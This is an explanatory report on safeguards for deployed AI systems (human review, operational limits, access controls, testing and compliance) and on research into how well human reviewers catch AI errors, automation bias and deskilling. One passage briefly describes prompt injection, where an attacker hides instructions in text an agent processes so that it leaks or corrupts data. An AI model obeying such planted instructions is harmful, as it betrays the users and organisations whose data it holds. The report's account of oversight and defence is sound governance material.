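# Human review, operational limits and access controls as safeguards for deployed AI systems

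## What are the safeguards around a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation has put to use, such as software that reads scans in a hospital, sorts claims in a benefits office, steers a vehicle or answers customers' emails. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). Some systems only advise a person, while others act by themselves. AI agents, for example, use software tools such as a database or a payment service to carry out a task in many steps, without instructions for each step.

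Two organisations are usually responsible for a deployed AI system: the provider, which supplies it, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Neither can expect the system to be right every time, so they add safeguards. Five are common across sectors, and each addresses a different kind of failure: human review, operational limits, access controls, safety testing and compliance frameworks.

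### Five safeguards and the failures they address

Human review guards against wrong outputs. A reviewer checks individual outputs or actions, such as a draft letter, a diagnosis or a proposed payment, and corrects them if necessary. Review is the most familiar part of human oversight, a wider term for the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce harm.

Operational limits are fixed bounds on where, when, how fast or how much a system may act, and they address action outside known conditions. Designers always make assumptions about a system's surroundings, and these can be wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be missing, damaged or deliberately altered. It also warns against assuming that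 a system will hand control to a person in an unusual situation. Many systems have no mechanism for doing so, even when their own uncertainty is high, so someone has to build the limits in.

Access controls are software-enforced rules that limit which data, tools and networks a system can reach, or who may use it. An agent that can read a customer database can leak its contents, and write access lets it corrupt them too. This may happen because the model makes a mistake, or because an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent processes, which is known as prompt injection. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information and media, therefore advises organisations to block a forbidden tool at the tool itself, which is more robust than a written instruction telling the agent not to use it.

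Safety testing is meant to find unknown defects. Before release, testers run the system on varied cases and check whether it completes the task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They also attempt disallowed actions to see whether the restrictions hold. Testing continues after release, partly because a model can lose accuracy when real conditions move away from those it was trained on, a problem called drift.

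Compliance frameworks are the laws, standards and internal rules that require someone to assess the risks, keep records, train staff and answer for the result. They address neglect by the organisation, since the other safeguards all weaken if nobody maintains them. For example, a reviewer's caseload can double, a temporary permission can stay in place for years, or a new version of the model can go live without new tests.

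The five safeguards overlap in practice. For example, a rule that an agent may not pay out more than a set sum without approval is both an operational limit and a form of human review. But the safeguards are poor substitutes for one another. The EDPS criticises relying on a human reviewer to make up for a weak system. It says that flawed software often produces subtle errors that even trained users miss, and that an organisation that counts on people to catch them may put off proper testing.

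One of IMDA's case studies describes an AI system with several safeguards. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its helpdesk software with an AI agent that handles internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of cases every two weeks.
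- For about 30%, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs.
- The remaining 10%, including security changes and releases to live systems, are closed to the agent.

IMDA's account describes the design and the saving in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so it illustrates how to assign safeguards but does not prove that this assignment works.

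### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of human oversight usually classify it by where the person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output, which then takes effect. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives everyday examples.

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. In a benefits office, the system might extract data from an applicant's documents, check it against other records and draft a decision. The applicant has no decision until an employee validates and signs the draft.

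With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's fraud system blocks a suspicious transaction at once, and an analyst can review the block and reverse it. A mistake affects the customer before the analyst sees it, so quick correction is important.

A human over the loop decides what the system is for and what limits it runs within, audits the results, and can suspend it. She doesn't follow individual cases or watch the system's activity live. For example, a company that uses AI to answer customers' emails might decide which questions the system may answer and leave the individual replies to it. datos.gob.es calls this arrangement "human in command".

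The vocabulary is not settled. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) published in 2020, treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop" and gives the example of a driver who changes a satellite navigation route during the trip. The Australian government's glossary, *Key terms*, lists "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but not "over the loop". A policy or contract that relies on one of these labels should therefore also state who may do what, and when.

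Under PDPC's scheme, the choice of arrangement depends mainly on how likely and how severe harm would be, but also on feasibility. The ride-hailing company Grab told PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for anyone to check, and that a poor allocation seldom hurts anybody. It therefore does not have people review individual allocations, but it keeps the model itself under review. High-speed financial trading is also too fast for case-by-case approval, but much more is at stake, so it must rely on other safeguards. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that human involvement does not take a system out of the EU's high-risk category.

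### Oversight as a layer around the task

Labels such as "human in the loop" specify where a person sits in the process, but not what that person should look for or who watches for problems that only show up across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller framework, which grew out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025.

One definition of human oversight is deliberate work by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an acceptable level. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named the people, trained them and given them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening, and several people may share the work. Its effectiveness is measured by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm,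 so a department could have an overseer for every system and still have ineffective oversight.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules and procedures they work under. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own task (reducing risk), its own staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology, such as a dashboard or an automatic warning. The layers describe roles, so one person can have a role in both, as a doctor does when she corrects a tool while using it.

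Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three types. Real-time oversight is meant to stop or change individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses patterns across many cases, over days or weeks, to change the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. All follow the same cycle: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

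Oversight can also have more or less demanding aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. She must understand the situation well enough to take over safely. Error detection is more demanding because the system is still running and its output may look plausible, so the overseer has to notice that it is wrong and decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which she overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally so that person and system together do better than either would separately. Unlike the other two aims, synergy also takes into account the damage people can do by "correcting" outputs that were right.

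### A head scan, step by step

In a hypothetical example, Gaube and colleagues apply the scheme to a hospital tool that checks CT scans of the head, which are cross-sectional X-ray images, for signs of bleeding.

The task layer comes first. When a patient has a scan in the emergency department, the tool analyses the images, highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist interprets the images and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. The tool's known weak spots include images blurred by movement, changes left by earlier operations, and harmless calcifications.

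The same radiologist oversees the tool in real time. She compares its flags and scores with the images, earlier scans and what she knows about the patient. If her reading differs from the tool's output, she looks more closely. She can ignore or override the output, re-examine a region, change the order of her cases, ask for a second opinion or call the stroke team. She also reports significant discrepancies, which connects her work to the next layer.

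Suppose the tool has begun to miss small bleeds on scans from one newly installed machine. Each radiologist sees perhaps one or two misses and corrects them. Only someone who looks across cases can see the pattern. This is the job of systemic oversight, which the example assigns to senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and the system's designers. Every week or month, and after any incident or software update, they examine how often the tool raises alerts, where clinicians override it and which problems staff have reported. They have to tell drift from random variation. Their broader powers let them have the model retrained, redesign its alerts, restrict it to certain patient groups or suspend it while they investigate.

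The hospital's compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies are responsible for compliance oversight. They check audit findings and adverse event reports against the tool's approved use, regardless of what local clinicians prefer. They can order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw certification. But they are the furthest from the patient, and by the time a case reaches them, harm may have occurred that only the radiologist could have prevented.

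### What a reviewer needs

The radiologist's check is useful only if she can recognise a problem and act on it.

A radiologist can catch a fault in an AI system only if signs of it exist, reach her in time and are visible on her screen. Gaube and colleagues list a scan that never reaches the AI server among the possible faults. If the display does not distinguish "no bleed found" from "not analysed", even an excellent radiologist may take the lack of an alert to mean that the AI found no bleed.

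An operator needs the authority to override the system's output and a working means of doing so. That authority has to be real in practice, because the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that operators hold back when they fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

Organisations often buy automation for its speed, but that can reduce the time available for human checks. The time a check takes depends on the judgement involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) observes that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows a traffic offence.

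The reviewer must know the field well enough to judge the output independently, and know the tool well enough to expect its typical mistakes. An expert in neuroanatomy, for example, may not know that the software confuses calcifications with blood.

Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have added a condition about motive. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer also needs "fitting intentions", meaning that she must actually want to reduce the risk. Much of this is outside her control, since an employer who rewards fast approvals will tend to get them. Experiments can test how reviewers perform when these conditions hold and when they do not.

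### Provider and deployer

The provider and the deployer split responsibility for those conditions. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, as set out by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops or commissions an AI system and markets it or brings it into use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the head-scan example, the software vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist, to whom the hospital has assigned oversight, is neither.

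Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer whose talk Langer and colleagues also summarise, described how the Act divides the work. The provider determines the oversight measures and either builds them into the product, as interface tools or operational constraints, or gives the deployer instructions for carrying them out. The deployer must then choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The radiologist's oversight therefore needs both organisations, because the information on her screen depends largely on the vendor, while her time and her standing to object depend on the hospital.

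According to Data Protection Report, a deployer can become a provider and take on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The same can happen to an employer that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs.

Agents often involve a longer chain of companies, because one may have trained the model, another built the agent, and others run the outside tools it calls. IMDA advises the deployer to specify in its contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask for technical features such as logs of every tool call and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier cannot offer these features, the deployer should look for another product or narrow the use, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

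## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Researchers use two rates to measure how well people review an AI system's outputs. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer catches, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes or blocks. Whether review reduces errors depends on both rates and on how often the system is wrong.

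For a yes-or-no decision, let e be the system's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus the ones she introduced, (1 − e)f:

errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. A reviewer catches 30 of them (60%) and misses 20. If she also wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 errors. The total is then 58, eight more than without review. She may not notice the problem, because more than 94% of the final decisions are right.

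This count treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If the system's errors endanger people and a wrongful override only causes a delay, review may be worth having even though it increases the total number of errors. In the example, review is worthwhile once the average system error does about 1.3 times as much harm as the average wrongful override. The formula also assumes there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. If there are more, a reviewer can spot an error and replace it with another, so d should count only the cases that end up correct.

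### Why better systems are harder to improve

Review helps only if d/f > (1 − e)/e, where d is the share of errors the reviewer catches (the detection rate), f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides (the false-override rate), and e is the system's error rate. The detection rate must be more than 4 times the false-override rate if the system is wrong 20% of the time, more than 19 times if it is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is wrong 1% of the time. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the false-override rate must therefore be below 15% at a 20% error rate, about 3% at a 5% error rate, and 0.6% at a 1% error rate.

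Human review reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above a break-even point, f/(d + f), where d is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 4% of correct outputs, the break-even rate is 6.25%. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, her review cuts the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 100 to 76. If the provider then halves the system's error rate to 5% and she works exactly as before, her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.

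Reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors when the system makes fewer of them, because the errors that remain tend to be the difficult ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition software, which scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match above a set threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike. The researchers had 801 untrained volunteers judge 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and three showed the same person.

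At a lenient setting, where the software wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21%. They also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches. Their miss rates varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. These figures describe hard cases, since the researchers chose the most confusable pairs.

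Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose the system in the example can pick out 200 doubtful cases that contain 40 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those, would catch 24 errors and add about 6, leaving roughly 32 instead of 58. How well this works depends on the system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records and calculated how many audits a clinician would have to check to reach 76% reliability. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. The calculation assumed a level of performance for the clinician, so the results compare the agents but don't show how well reviewers catch mistakes.

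### People and AI together against either alone

Many experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't, which shows whether the AI helps them. To judge whether human review improves the AI's results, researchers also need to measure how the AI performs alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

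The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). On decisions with a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images they did slightly better (g = 0.19), though this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does.

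In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the error rate rose from 27% for the AI alone to 31% when people were involved. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

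Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the results are partly out of date. The same team has since built a review of generative AI experiments that AI agents update automatically. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this link may reflect other features of those experiments. The agents also extracted the data, and the team checked only small samples by hand.

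### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Researchers can plant errors to test how a specialist reacts to a particular mistake, since averages across tasks reveal little about this. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

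Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced radiologists 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The study is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, but weaker evidence about working hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital would probably tolerate. The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to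 read even without it.

Later reader studies had similar results. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a case as clear, and the readers spent less time looking at the cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the marks. This is encouraging for expert review, though the study had only nine readers.

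### Hiring and lending with fair and unfair AI

Reviewers are often expected to catch discrimination as well as factual errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

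In the study, 528 members of the public did an arithmetic task and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers trained simple prediction models on the results. The "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" model used neither gender nor nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of the people who had done the tasks, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told them which model they had and warned that the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

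The warning did not measurably change how closely people followed the advice. Without a model's advice, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either model. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. If a reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often (d = f), she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

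### Physicians and language models

The professionals in that experiment saw grades from a small statistical model. Language models instead give advice in fluent prose, often with references, and several recent experiments have tested whether physicians can tell when that advice is wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answers of CORA, a tool that cites medical sources, and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that newer ones have overtaken. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

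CORA clearly improved the physicians' accuracy. Over the 736 answers, they made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA. CORA alone made 92, according to a calculation from the published counts. When CORA was wrong, the physicians using it still ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, a detection rate of 34%. When CORA was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, a false-override rate of about 10%. Their review therefore added a net 36 errors to CORA's answers.

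Physicians did worst when a mistake looked well sourced. When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did.

More accurate models are even harder for reviewers to improve on. On a larger set of questions, a version of CORA that ran on GPT-5 was 93% accurate. To improve on that, physicians would need a detection rate more than 13 times their false-override rate. In the experiment, their detection rate was about three times their false-override rate.

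Reviewers trained to use AI can still miss its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, which for half of the physicians contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% among physicians offered the unaltered advice and 73.3% among those offered the flawed advice. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference reflects being offered flawed advice, whether or not the physicians read it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a later trial of 72 physicians, which planted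 errors in advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and found that accuracy warnings raised scores by 7.6 points.

Reviewers of AI-written drafts miss errors too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in which primary care physicians checked draft replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty ones. Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

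### What the measured rates imply

Few studies report both how often reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes and how often they reject its correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both for an AI system that scores teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

The table lists these figures alongside those from the earlier experiments, with the break-even error rate for each group. Where a study does not state d and f directly, they are derived from its published results.

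| Reviewers | Detection rate (d) | False-override rate (f) | Review helps only if the system errs in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% of cases |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Untrained face reviewers, lenient setting (Edakoth and colleagues) | 91.5% | 33% | 27% |
| Untrained face reviewers, strict setting (Edakoth and colleagues) | 79% | 33% | 29% |
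| Physicians with CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Experts on teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 19% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the figures in the last column are high throughout. They are probably higher than in routine work, because experimenters choose difficult material and people are more likely to overrule a correct answer on a hard case than on an easy one. The *EduPanel* row also counts every disagreement as an override, although the experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. This matters because an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct still reaches the person affected.

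### Where reviewers did reduce errors

Human review helps most when the first draft is poor. The paper *For the record*, which reviews software that turns consultations into clinical notes, cites a speech recognition study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. With so many errors to find, even a fairly careless reviewer would have done more good than harm. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to catch than wrong words, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

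Experts do not always follow an AI system's wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model, *PulmoFoundation*, made wrong predictions in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 of those 120 readings got worse because a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction. Pathologists' accuracy improved more often than it fell.

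AI can also help people whose job is already to check. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court may rule for the other side by default, but someone should first verify the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who used an AI assistant with citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, took over 25% less time per requirement, and made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance of the debt. This shows that the assistant improved the reviewers' work, which may be all the evidence a court needs if it must keep a human decision-maker, but not that the reviewers did better than the assistant would have done alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) points to the same gap in medicine, where physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in three randomised trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions.

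### From the laboratory to working reviewers

Researchers running laboratory experiments know the right answer to every case, so they can count the errors that reviewers miss, which nobody might ever discover in ordinary work. They can also give two groups the same material, change only the AI's advice, and attribute any difference in the results to that advice.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize from experiments to real work. In experiments, a quarter or half of the outputs may be wrong, because a realistic error rate would require thousands of cases to produce enough mistakes to study. A reviewer who sees one error a week may be less alert than a participant who sees three in an hour. Sessions are also too short to show much about fatigue or habits that form over months. On the other hand, a working professional may know the patient, have a colleague to ask and be personally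 accountable for the result.

A detection rate measured on one group of people may also not hold for another. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The face recognition volunteers had no training, and trained examiners would probably have done better. But the volunteers also worked without seeing the software's verdict, which in real use might have swayed them towards accepting a false match.

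Evidence from real workplaces shows that qualified people miss AI errors, but seldom shows how often. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which both the lawyer who filed nonexistent court cases and the trial judge who relied on them in an order had missed the error. Peer reviewers at leading research conferences have also missed fabricated references. These incidents are known because someone eventually caught the error. There is no matching count of the fabrications that lawyers, judges and referees removed in time, or of the genuine references they wrongly struck out, so neither d nor f can be calculated from these incidents.

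## Why does human review weaken, and what strengthens it?

Reviewers miss an AI system's errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A radiologist who believes a wrong suggestion needs different help from a plant operator who has stopped looking at the screen. Psychologists and engineers studied these problems in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed, so some of the best-supported findings concern older kinds of automation.

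### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related failures, complacency and automation bias. Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, like the mammogram readers who found fewer cancers when the AI had marked a case as clear. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, like the inexperienced readers who called fewer brain scans unremarkable after seeing false marks on them.

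Complacency means checking too little because the automation usually works. It arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so someone who must also answer the phone and update records is more at risk than someone who only monitors the system.

Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Teams show the bias too, so adding a second reviewer will not necessarily prevent it. Attention is central to both failures, so an employer would probably gain more by removing a reviewer's competing tasks than by telling her to be careful.

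### Rare errors, first answers and lost context

People are poor at watching for things that seldom happen. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day from a system with a 0.5% error rate will meet about one error a day. She has something to read in every case, while the people in those experiments mostly had nothing to do, but her job becomes more like theirs as the system makes fewer errors.

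Anchoring is the tendency to be influenced by the first answer one sees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This can happen even to a reviewer who distrusts the system, since seeing a colleague's answer first would influence her in the same way.

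A reviewer also needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of the circumstances around the decision. People who do a task themselves build this understanding as they work. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has no time to do this. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem among software developers, who become distant from code that an AI agent wrote and then struggle to find even simple faults in it.

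Time pressure can weaken review even when the reviewer is alert and sceptical. If she has 400 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only 160 of them and must approve the other 240 without one.

Employers can pressure reviewers to agree with the system, often without meaning to. If an override requires a written justification and an approval requires one click, approving is easier. Employers can also apply pressure openly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

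### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants in which operators watch automatic controllers and take over when something goes wrong. She argued that automation can make the operator's job harder, in steps that later writers have applied to many other systems:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. The operator now mainly monitors the controller and takes over if it fails.
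2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and recall it less easily when they seldom need it.
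4. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual at a time when she has less.
5. Monitoring does not make up for this, because it gives little practice and people cannot do it well for long.
6. The more reliable the automation, the less practice the operator gets. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

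Bainbridge also pointed out that organisations install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" where human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions in the first place.

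That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of review, because checking can be much easier than producing, as when a lawyer looks up whether a cited case exists. The argument about skill is harder to rebut. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have the same skills. An organisation could therefore get good results from human oversight for years and then lose them as staff retire.

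### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

Bainbridge's argument predicts that people who work with automation will do worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

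In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software was introduced, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

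Before they began using the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

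It is much less certain that AI caused the fall. The study compared two periods without randomisation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

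In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall. Skill loss could produce the same pattern if the software made up for only part of it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided colonoscopy may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors are performing below their earlier level.

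Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. They use this argument to discount other time effects, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. They suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

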